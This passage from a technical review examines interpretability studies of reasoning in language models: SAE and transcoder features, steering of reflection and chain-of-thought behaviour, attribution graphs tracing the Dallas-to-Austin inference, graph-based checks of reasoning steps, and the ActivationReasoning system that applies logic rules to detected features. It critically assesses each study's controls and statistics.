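Like Wang and colleagues' chunk-level SAEs, the SAEs in two other papers are trained on units longer than a token. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought into steps at line breaks and train an SAE on one activation per step, taken at the break. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) instead averages the activations over each sentence. A language model then names the function of the sentences that activate each feature.

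Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 500 mathematics problems and a small dictionary of 2,048 features. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. They found the features most active on reflection, left out those that were also strongly active on other behaviours, and averaged the remaining directions into one direction w. At the end of every step, they changed the activation as follows:

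h′ = h + α·(w · h)·w

The published formula has a minus sign, but the reported results fit only a plus sign. With a plus sign, α = −1 removes the component along w, and α = 1 doubles it. The change therefore depends on the existing component. If that component is negative, "amplifying" reflection makes it more negative.

| α | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps on AIME 2025 | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

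This direction gives smooth control over a recognisable behaviour, and it also worked on science and logic questions. However, the steering is again applied at the final layer, and only at the last token of each step, so it directly affects only the first word of the next step. GPT-5's labels would also have been enough to compute an ordinary difference in means, but the main results on reflection don't include one.

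Zhang and colleagues found a second set of directions without behaviour labels, by searching for features that make the model's next-token predictions more confident. Steering with this "confidence" direction cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, again a difference of one problem. Removing more than 60% of the reflection steps changed accuracy so little that much of the reflection was probably not helping this model.

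They also mixed three confidence directions, tuning the weights separately for each problem. This raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and used 13.69% fewer tokens. They compared it with two methods that use no SAE. The fixed direction had not raised accuracy, so much of the gain may have come from the tuning.

Zhang and colleagues support their method with a theorem that, under ideal conditions, any local optimum of SAE training recovers the model's true directions. Two training runs often find different features, which would not happen if real SAEs met those conditions.

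### Comparing verbal and symbolic solutions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted to avoid features for commas and sentence breaks, which are active in any chain of thought. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who attacked SAE features with single tokens.) GPT-4.1 wrote two versions of the reasoning for each of 100 problems, one in words and one in symbols. The score of a feature is the average size of the difference between the two:

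score = average over problems of |v − s|

Here v is the feature's mean value on the verbal version and s is its mean value on the symbolic version. A comma feature with values of 5.0 and 4.9 scores 0.1, while a feature for numeric expressions with values of 0.5 and 4.0 scores 3.5.

For one SAE, this formula still ranked many irrelevant features highly, so the researchers averaged the differences before taking the absolute value. If a feature's difference is +2 on one problem and −2 on the next, the original score is 2 and the revised score is 0.

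A more basic problem is that the subtraction would remove any feature that tracked the reasoning itself. Both versions describe the same reasoning, so such a feature would have similar values in both. The subtraction would cancel it out along with the features for commas, and leave features for the form of the text.

Steering with the selected features raised accuracy in ten of twelve comparisons across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, mostly by one to five points. Li and colleagues searched for good features and strengths on 300 GSM8K problems and report their GSM8K results on a 300-problem subset, where three points is nine problems. One baseline also looks broken, since Llama 3.1 8B without steering scored 24.8% on multiple-choice high-school mathematics, about the same as guessing. The researchers penalized repeated tokens, which could lower accuracy in mathematics, where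 solutions often repeat the same numbers.

The reported increase in answer length after steering was measured on the quarter of questions with the shortest original answers. Answers chosen for being unusually short will tend to be longer when generated again, even if the steered feature has no effect.

Their best control used no SAE. For each problem, they took the difference between the average verbal and symbolic activations. They made these differences the columns of a matrix A and steered along one of the leading eigenvectors of AAᵀ, which are the directions along which the verbal and symbolic versions differ most. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this matched SAE steering on GSM8K, beat it on two other benchmarks and fell 0.4 points short on the fourth, so the SAE wasn't necessary for these gains.

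### Swapping features between two runs

Chen and colleagues moved feature values from one run to another instead of adding a direction. They gave two Pythia models a GSM8K problem either alone, which they called the direct condition, or after three worked examples, which they called the chain-of-thought condition. They replaced K feature values at layer 2 on the last input token of the direct run with those from the chain-of-thought run. They then decoded the edited feature values, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

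In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, swapping just two features from the larger of two dictionaries raised the answer's log-probability by more than 3.2. If these are natural logarithms, the answer became about 25 times as likely. It could still have been very unlikely, and Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy. The 70-million-parameter model showed no reliable gain and often got worse.

Chen and colleagues also ran a control with random features. In the larger model, these often worked better than the features that differed most between the two runs. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

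Another explanation is that the gain has little to do with the swapped features. The experiment draws the random features from the whole dictionary of at least 10,240 entries. Most of those should be inactive in both runs, so swapping them would only replace zero with zero. But the method also replaces the original activation with a decoded one, which might raise the log-probability by itself. A run that decoded the activation without swapping any features would show whether it does.

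Another concern is that Chen and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the two conditions and don't make clear which one supplied the swapped values. If both did, feature 12 in one SAE had no connection with feature 12 in the other.

### Starting a chain of thought with a single push

Steering can also make a model start reasoning when the prompt asks for an immediate answer. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, compared feature values under a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt as the model was about to write its first token. They took the features with the largest differences and tested each one by steering on training problems. The intervention raises the feature's score a before the cutoff:

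a′ = a + α · (average size of a)

This can switch on an inactive feature. As in clamping, they correct for the SAE's reconstruction error.

One study steers only at the first generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering one feature (8629, at layer 19) this way raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% from chain-of-thought prompting. The effect nearly vanished when the steering came a few tokens later. As a compromise, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) weakens the steering from token to token.

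Steering replaces the instruction to reason step by step, but the model still writes out its steps. Its answers averaged 83 tokens, compared with 17 under the direct prompt and 234 under the chain-of-thought prompt. In one GSM8K example, the model's most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols such as "$" and "16" before steering, and "Let" afterwards. A model that has written "Let" will normally go on to explain. The main experiments don't include the obvious control, which is to start the unsteered model's answer with "Let".

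The paper does compare SAE features with the average activation difference between the two prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with this difference reached 68.4%, about 90% of the SAE's gain. It did almost nothing on Qwen3-4B (34.6%, compared with 60.0% for the SAE) and little on Gemma 3 4B (16.2%, compared with 74.0%). The SAE method had more chances to succeed, since it could choose the features that worked best in training and used five on Qwen and ten on Gemma, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap on Gemma.

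#### A feature that writes better than it reads

Feature 8629 is a poor detector of the behaviour it triggers. On 200 GSM8K problems, its highest value over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 under the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 under the direct one. This value had a correlation of 0.14 with the type of prompt, which therefore accounted for about 2% of the variation, and a correlation of −0.02 with correct chain-of-thought answers.

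When He et al. asked the model to restate problems using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without any calculation, the feature was even less active than under the direct prompt, so it isn't just a detector for connecting words. The candidate features also depended heavily on the dataset. The top 25 from GSM8K shared only about four features with the top 25 from a logical deduction task and about five with the top 25 from GPQA.

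#### Suppression and the token limit

He and colleagues also suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B during chain-of-thought prompting. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the answers stayed about the same length. They conclude that the features contribute to reliable reasoning, but they don't report suppressing 25 unrelated, equally active features for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that suppressing any of three strong features reduced mathematical notation by roughly 30 to 40 instances per 1,000 tokens. Some of the accuracy lost in Qwen3-4B could likewise come from damage to the format of the answers.

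A token limit probably distorts some of the comparisons with chain-of-thought prompting. On GPQA, the Qwen models' chain-of-thought answers averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation, and accuracy was 15.6% and 18.8%, well below chance. A 512-token limit seems to have cut off most of the answers. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B could write more than 3,500 tokens, steering raised its GPQA accuracy from 34.3% to 41.4%, close to the 42.9% of normal chain-of-thought generation. This gain seems to count against He and colleagues' suggestion that GPQA relies little on multi-step reasoning.

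### How the results compare

The table gives representative results. For SAE-Steering, the baseline is adding "wait" without steering. "First-token push" is He and colleagues' method.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Baseline | Steered | Random-direction or non-SAE control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonScore, best of ten features | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 66.7% | Not in the main experiments |
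| SAE-Steering | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Wrong MATH-500 answers corrected | 21% | 33% | Non-SAE: 22% |
| SAE-Steering | Qwen3-8B | Wrong AIME 2025 answers corrected | 7% | 14% | Non-SAE: 8% |
| Confidence direction | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.0% | None for the fixed direction |
| Verbal–symbolic difference | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K, 300 problems | 82.7% | 85.7% | Non-SAE: 85.7% |
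| Verbal–symbolic difference | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500, levels 3 and 4 | 78.1% | 79.8% | Non-SAE: 82.8% |
| Feature swapping | Pythia-2.8B | GSM8K | No accuracy reported | Log-probability rose | Random features: often better |
| First-token push | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 24.5% | 73.3% | Non-SAE: 68.4% |
| First-token push | Llama 3.1 8B | Logical deduction | 50.8% | 61.6% | Non-SAE: 56.0% |
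| First-token push | Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 8.4% | 74.0% | Non-SAE: 16.2% |

None of the accuracy gains in the table is reported with a control that steers along a random direction of the same size. Directions found without an SAE sometimes work as well as SAE features or better, though SAE features do clearly better on Gemma and in correcting MATH-500 answers.

### Style, strategy and valid conclusions

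There is strong evidence that steering changes style. Several teams used it to lengthen or shorten the reasoning, and the number of reflection steps closely tracked the steering strength. There is also good evidence that steering changes strategy, if "using a strategy" means writing text that carries it out. SAE-Steering was better at producing such text than directly boosting the keywords, and the corrected MATH-500 answers suggest that the new strategy sometimes helps the model solve the problem.

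These experiments all score final answers, so none of them tests whether conclusions follow more reliably from premises. A model can reach a right answer through a bad step. Accuracy can also rise because the model writes out steps it would otherwise have skipped, even if it is no better at any single inference.

The logical deduction task from He and colleagues comes closest to testing logical reasoning, since the model must work out an answer from stated constraints on three objects. Steering raised accuracy in five of six models under the direct prompt, but an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt did better than steering in four of the six. Comparing steered and unsteered models that both write out their steps is more telling, because a feature that improved inference should help there too.

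| Model, logical deduction | Chain-of-thought prompt | With steering added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.2% | 96.8% |

Only Gemma 3 4B improved by more than two points. The chain-of-thought prompt had lowered its score from the 59.6% it got when answering directly, and steering may have corrected whatever caused the drop. For the other models, the results fit He and colleagues' view that the feature starts a mode of reasoning but does little to improve reasoning already under way.

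A direct test would change one premise of a problem and check whether the conclusion changes exactly when it should. If the problems were in formal logic, a proof checker could also verify every step without steering, with steering, and with steering of equal size in a random direction.

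## Changing intermediate steps inside a multi-step inference

A right answer doesn't show that a model reached it through the right steps. One way to check is to change an intermediate fact inside the model and see whether the conclusion changes to match. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a question that requires identifying the state that contains Dallas and then naming that state's capital. They first had to find the features that represent the intermediate answer and trace what those features affect.

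### Why the graphs use transcoders

An SAE describes the activation at one point in a model. SAE features at two layers usually have an MLP between them, and because an MLP's output isn't proportional to its input, there is no simple formula for the effect of one feature on the other. Researchers can measure the effect by switching off one feature at a time and rerunning the model, which is slow. They can also estimate it from gradients, which is faster but less accurate, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis.

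A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse list of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

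Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the feature values at that layer, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The Dallas result therefore comes from transcoder features rather than plain SAE features, although transcoders also show feature splitting and absorption.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with a transcoder that had 10 million features in total. They tested the altered model only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and its top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

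### From features to a graph of causes

A stand-in that agrees with the model half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws from earlier ones, and the scaling factors that normalise activations. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's score before its cutoff is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

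A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's value and w_(s→t) is the weight between the two on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature with value 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 2 to that feature's score.

Many effects pass through several features. To count them, Ameisen and colleagues take the sizes of all contributions to each node, scale them to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix N. The total influence is

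B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

N² gives the strength of routes with two links, N³ the strength of routes with three, and so on. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to the answer "Austin", the route through "Texas" has strength 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct link of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "Austin" brings the total influence to 0.4. Removing the least influential nodes usually makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

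The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because single features are often too specific. For example, they found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it by changing feature values in that model and measuring the effects. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. In a broader test, the same change had similar effects on the frozen stand-in and the original model one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the effects became less similar over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, which is a problem for studying multi-step reasoning.

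### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

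Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

For the swap, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the second step must depend on which state the features represent.

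This doesn't require anything like a general rule, though. Adding up two sets of associations could be enough, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Possible answer | Support from "California" | Support from "say a capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Los Angeles | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Austin | 0 | 3 | 3 |

#### How strong the changes had to be

Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. The strength needed to insert a replacement varied, and was higher for places that aren't US states. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, and features taken from another prompt often had to be set well above their usual values.

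With attention frozen, inhibiting "Dallas" almost has to weaken "Texas" because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph, so this effect is only weak confirmation. Later effects, especially on the final answer, are more informative.

The swaps are individual demonstrations, with no success rate across the states. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs and a biased sample, and they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A fuller test would fix one intervention strength and one layer in advance and try all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states. It could also include prompts about the state's governor, since replacing Texas with California should change that answer too.

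An arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues shows why the count matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one set of features for the last digit and another for the rough size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

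#### What the graph leaves unexplained

Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. In the graph, the answer "B" led back to a feature that marks the correct option, but nothing showed how the model identified 1945 as correct. The same gap would matter for logic problems, because solving them largely involves choosing which premise to use next.

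The transcoder's errors are a second gap because they feed into the graph without any explanation. In the graph for a disguised malware request, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when the model's answer depends on those features having been switched off.

Graphs built with cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the model takes. For the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using an ordinary transcoder at each layer produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at the first layer. The number of steps in a graph is therefore not a reliable measure of the number in the model.

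### How often a swap works

The two-step route also appears without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question they found 257 influential neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues had found. Multiplying a group's values by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the top answer for every group except "state".

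Arora and colleagues also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions. In more than half of them, changing the neuron's value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is better evidence than a single example, but the intervention removes the second step, from state to capital, and doesn't change the intermediate fact, which is the state.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports success rates for swapping activations in a model that reasons in vectors without writing out its intermediate steps. The researchers paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate results, and copied the whole residual stream from one to the other. At the first three reasoning positions, the answer changed to the other problem's in 90.1%, 80.1% and 71.5% of cases. By the sixth position, the rate was 0.5%. A swap can evidently fail just because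 it comes too late. The experiment replaced entire activations, so it doesn't show that replacing a few sparse features would have been enough.

Results on facts that a model learned in training are much weaker. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step questions, such as where the author of a given work died. When a sentence ended in "was written by", the logit lens placed the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. In the two-step questions, it did so for at most 0.1% at the point where the model needed the author. Inserting the activation that the model has when it reads the author's name raised accuracy on 758 questions from 27% to 39%, so most answers were still wrong even with the intermediate fact supplied.

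They also looked for a general repair by fitting a linear map from the activation in the two-step question to the activation that worked. They fitted the map using half of the authors as examples, and it didn't help with the other half.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar limit in models trained on facts about 100,000 people. For people left out of part of the training, a model could separately name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but it almost always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend in a single question. A model with a general rule for chaining facts would need only those two facts to answer.

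### Checking reasoning steps by their graphs

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) tested whether a faulty step leaves a recognisable trace in the graph. The researchers replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each step of a chain of thought. A classifier predicted whether each step was correct from summary statistics of its graph, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they were connected.

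The first two columns below give the chance that a wrong step gets a higher error score than a correct one, so random guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier | Right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
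| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% |

The graphs clearly carry information about errors that the other methods, including probes on the average activation, missed. But the classifier would raise far too many false alarms to be a practical checker. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so to catch 19 of the 20 wrong steps in 10,000, it would have to flag about 7,900 correct ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method requires too much computation for routine use and present it as a research tool.

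The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored the GSM8K score to 70.6%. These results are consistent with the classifier learning the typical mistakes of each task rather than a sign of invalid inference common to all of them. The shape of the graph mattered less than the paper's title suggests. On arithmetic, removing the statistics about connections lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those about feature values and influence lowered it to 88.3%.

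#### Two corrected errors

Zhao and colleagues used the method to correct a model's mistake in evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the second step, and they used the graph to trace the error to feature 91814, a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer. They corrected another error by amplifying a feature that was too weak.

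The repair may only have changed a word choice, since the faulty step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so lowering the probability of "Multiply" might have worked just as well. Zhao and colleagues don't report testing this. Zeroing the feature also can't serve as a rule for the order of operations, because the next step needs a multiplication. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept, and two cases are too few to estimate how often such a repair would succeed.

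### Causal Concept Graphs

The graphs so far come from the model's own weights. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, instead learn the links between features from data on which ones tend to be active together. They trained small SAEs on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. Each SAE had 256 features, with 13 active per question, and took as input the average activation over the whole prompt.

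They put the values of the 64 most often active features in a table C, with one row per question, and looked for weights W that predict each feature from the others:

minimise ‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W), with h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

The second term keeps the number of links small. The third is zero only if the links form no loops, which means no feature can cause itself. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 links.

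To score a graph, they set a feature to zero and computed the average change in the features it points to. They did this for the 20 features with the most outgoing links and divided each effect by that of a random feature, capping the ratio at 10.

| How the 20 features were chosen | Causal score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing links in the graph | 5.654 |
| Largest variance | 3.382 |
| Largest values | 2.479 |
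| At random | 1.032 |

These numbers provide very little evidence about cause and effect in GPT-2, because Meherab and colleagues computed the changes inside the fitted graph and never reran the language model. Since the graph is linear, the change in feature j from removing feature i is the value of i times W_ij. All the features also come from the same layer, and activations at one layer can't affect each other within a single run of the model, so a link between two of them can at most reflect a common cause in earlier layers.

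The comparison also favours the graph because random features often have no outgoing links, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches its cap. If half the random features were like this, they alone would add as much as 5 points to the average. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing only with features that have outgoing links. They also used the same questions for training and testing, and their second row is a simplified substitute for an established method of tracing causes.

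LogiQA, the benchmark closest to formal logic, had the highest score of the three (5.771), but GPT-2 may never have seen its premises. The paper's chart of prompt lengths puts LogiQA prompts near zero words because the context is stored in separate fields, and GPT-2 may have received only the text counted in the chart.

### Composition and logical rules

The Sacramento answer is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two facts on that prompt. But a model that has learned a logical rule must be able to infer "x is a B" from "every A is a B" and "x is an A" for any A, B and x, including invented words it has never seen. State capitals can't test this, because the model could have learned each state's capital separately.

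Formal logic problems are a better test because they supply all the facts and rules. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) examined a three-layer transformer that solved such problems perfectly and found that it relied on several attention blocks working together. The paper also used interventions to identify parts of Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B that were necessary and sufficient for the task. The two models seemed to use similar strategies.

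*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of work to written chains of thought with several deductions. It treats each problem as a graph of facts and rules and looks for the parts of the model that carry out steps such as choosing a premise. It locates these steps at tokens to which several models assign a low probability.

These studies make it plausible that models have some reusable mechanisms for deduction. But finding these mechanisms doesn't let anyone make the model apply a chosen rule every time, so some researchers supply the rules from outside the model.

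## Applying logical rules to detected features

A language model may apply a rule in one problem but not in the next, whereas an ordinary logic program applies it every time. ActivationReasoning, a system Helff and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, combines the two. It uses SAE features to detect which concepts a text mentions, a logic program to apply if-then rules to those concepts, and steering to push the language model towards the program's conclusion.

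### Turning features into concepts

Every concept in the system has a name, a score and a threshold. The score can be the value of a single feature, a weighted average of several features, or the output of a decision tree, which is a short series of yes/no tests on feature values that ends in a probability.

Helff and colleagues usually choose features for a concept, such as "bridge", by contrastive selection, using tokens labelled for that concept. They assign a feature by hand only when its meaning is unambiguous.

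A weighted average of several features should be less sensitive to rewording than a single feature. Suppose three features for "red" have the values 4, 3 and 2 and the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is 3.3. If a paraphrase switches off the first feature, the score falls to 1.3, which is still above a threshold of 1. If the concept relied on the first feature alone, it would no longer be detected.

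The weights are all positive, so an extra active feature can only raise the score. Decision trees can also express exceptions. For hate speech, a tree can require features for slurs and for demeaning stereotypes, but not classify the text as hate speech if other features suggest it is educational.

The system picks the threshold τ that gives the highest balanced accuracy on labelled examples:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of positive examples at or above τ + share of negative examples below τ)

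Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to examples with and without the concept, which is a problem when the concept is rare. A detector that catches 95% of bridge tokens and rejects 95% of other tokens has a balanced accuracy of 95%. But if only one token in 1,000 is about a bridge, about 98% of the tokens that pass the threshold are false alarms, and the logic program would treat each of them as a fact.

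### From concepts to propositions

The system stores its detections in an activation matrix A, with one row per concept and one column per token. A second version has a single value per concept for the whole text:

A_local[c, t] = max(a(c, t) − τ_c, 0)

A_global[c] = max(mean of a(c, t) over all tokens − τ_c, 0)

Here a(c, t) is the score of concept c at token t. The local and global versions suit different concepts. If "bridge" has a threshold of 1 and scores 8 on one token of a 20-token sentence and 0 on the rest, its local value at that token is 7. Its average is only 0.4, so it is absent from the global version. Sarcasm might score 1.5 on every token and pass the same threshold in both versions.

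A positive value makes the proposition "concept c is present" true, but most arguments need a stronger statement than this. For example, "There is no bridge in San Francisco" mentions a bridge and San Francisco but denies that the city has one. A list of the concepts present would probably look much the same for "There is a bridge in San Francisco". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes features for concepts from features that may stand for propositions, or for attitudes such as uncertainty.

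The paper's running example has this weakness. It infers the Golden Gate Bridge from three detected concepts:

bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge

But the Bay Bridge also ends in San Francisco, so a sentence about it would satisfy the rule too. The logic program would then reach a false conclusion even though it applied the rule correctly.

### Forward chaining on a PrOntoQA problem

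The program uses forward chaining. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to its list of true propositions, and repeats until nothing new follows. Helff and colleagues tested this on PrOntoQA, a benchmark of deduction problems about invented categories. In one problem, the task is to decide whether "Alex is not fast" is true or false from 25 sentences, including "Each lempus is a vumpus" and "Alex is a lempus".

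The system receives these sentences as ready-made rules, such as lempus → vumpus and alex → lempus. The language model reads only the question. Once the system has detected "alex" there, the rules give the following conclusions:

| Round | New conclusions |
|---|---|
| 1 | dumpus, **lempus** |
| 2 | lorpus, not dull, orange, rompus, **vumpus** |
| 3 | muffled, snowy, tumpus, **shumpus** |
| 4 | shy, jompus, mean, **impus** |
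| 5 | transparent, not temperate, sterpus, **zumpus** |
| 6 | wooden, brimpus, wumpus, **not fast** |
| 7 | floral |

The path to the answer, in bold, runs from lempus through vumpus, shumpus, impus and zumpus to "not fast", so the statement is true. The program also derives 18 facts that the question doesn't need, but this takes almost no computation. If a conclusion is wrong, anyone can trace it to the rule or detection that caused it, which is much harder with a language model's own reasoning.

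The rules in this example cannot distinguish between individuals. Suppose the problem also had a numpus called Sam, numpuses were fast, and the question mentioned both names. The program would derive both "fast" and "not fast", because neither proposition is tied to a particular individual.

### Writing the conclusion back into the model

The program's conclusion still has to reach the answer, and the system uses steering for this:

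h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v

For a concept with one feature, v is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1. Multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the push proportional to the activation's length, so the same α gives a similar relative push in models whose activations differ in length. On PrOntoQA, Helff and colleagues used α = 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4 for Gemma 2 9B. If v is at right angles to the activation, these strengths rotate the activation by about 27 and 22 degrees.

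They found the features for reading automatically but picked the steering directions for "True" and "False" by hand from the SAE's decoder. This makes sense because a feature that detects the word "True" won't necessarily make the model write it. But the PrOntoQA results therefore depend on someone having found two directions that work. This is easy with only two possible answers, but a system that had to write many different conclusions would need a reliable direction for each.

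### Results on three reasoning benchmarks

Helff and colleagues used two benchmarks besides PrOntoQA. In Rail2Country, which is new, the colours of a train's cars match a country's flag. ProverQA has logic problems in more natural language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Steps" are rule applications, and "CoT" means the model wrote out a chain of thought.

| Model | PrOntoQA, 1 step | PrOntoQA, 5 steps | Rail2Country, named colours | Rail2Country, similes | ProverQA, easy | ProverQA, hard |
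|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 50.3 | 41.0 | 29.7 | 43.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, CoT | 77.8 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 47.3 | 74.8 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ActivationReasoning | 95.0 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 62.7 | 92.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 25.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, CoT | 86.3 | 45.1 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ActivationReasoning | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 69.6 |
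| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.0 | 64.4 | 83.7 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 44.2 |

The paper's headline gains of about 45 points on PrOntoQA are relative to base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned versions with a chain of thought are a fairer comparison. Against them, the gain on one-step problems falls to 17 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, but on five-step problems it is still 36 points for Llama and 48 for Gemma.

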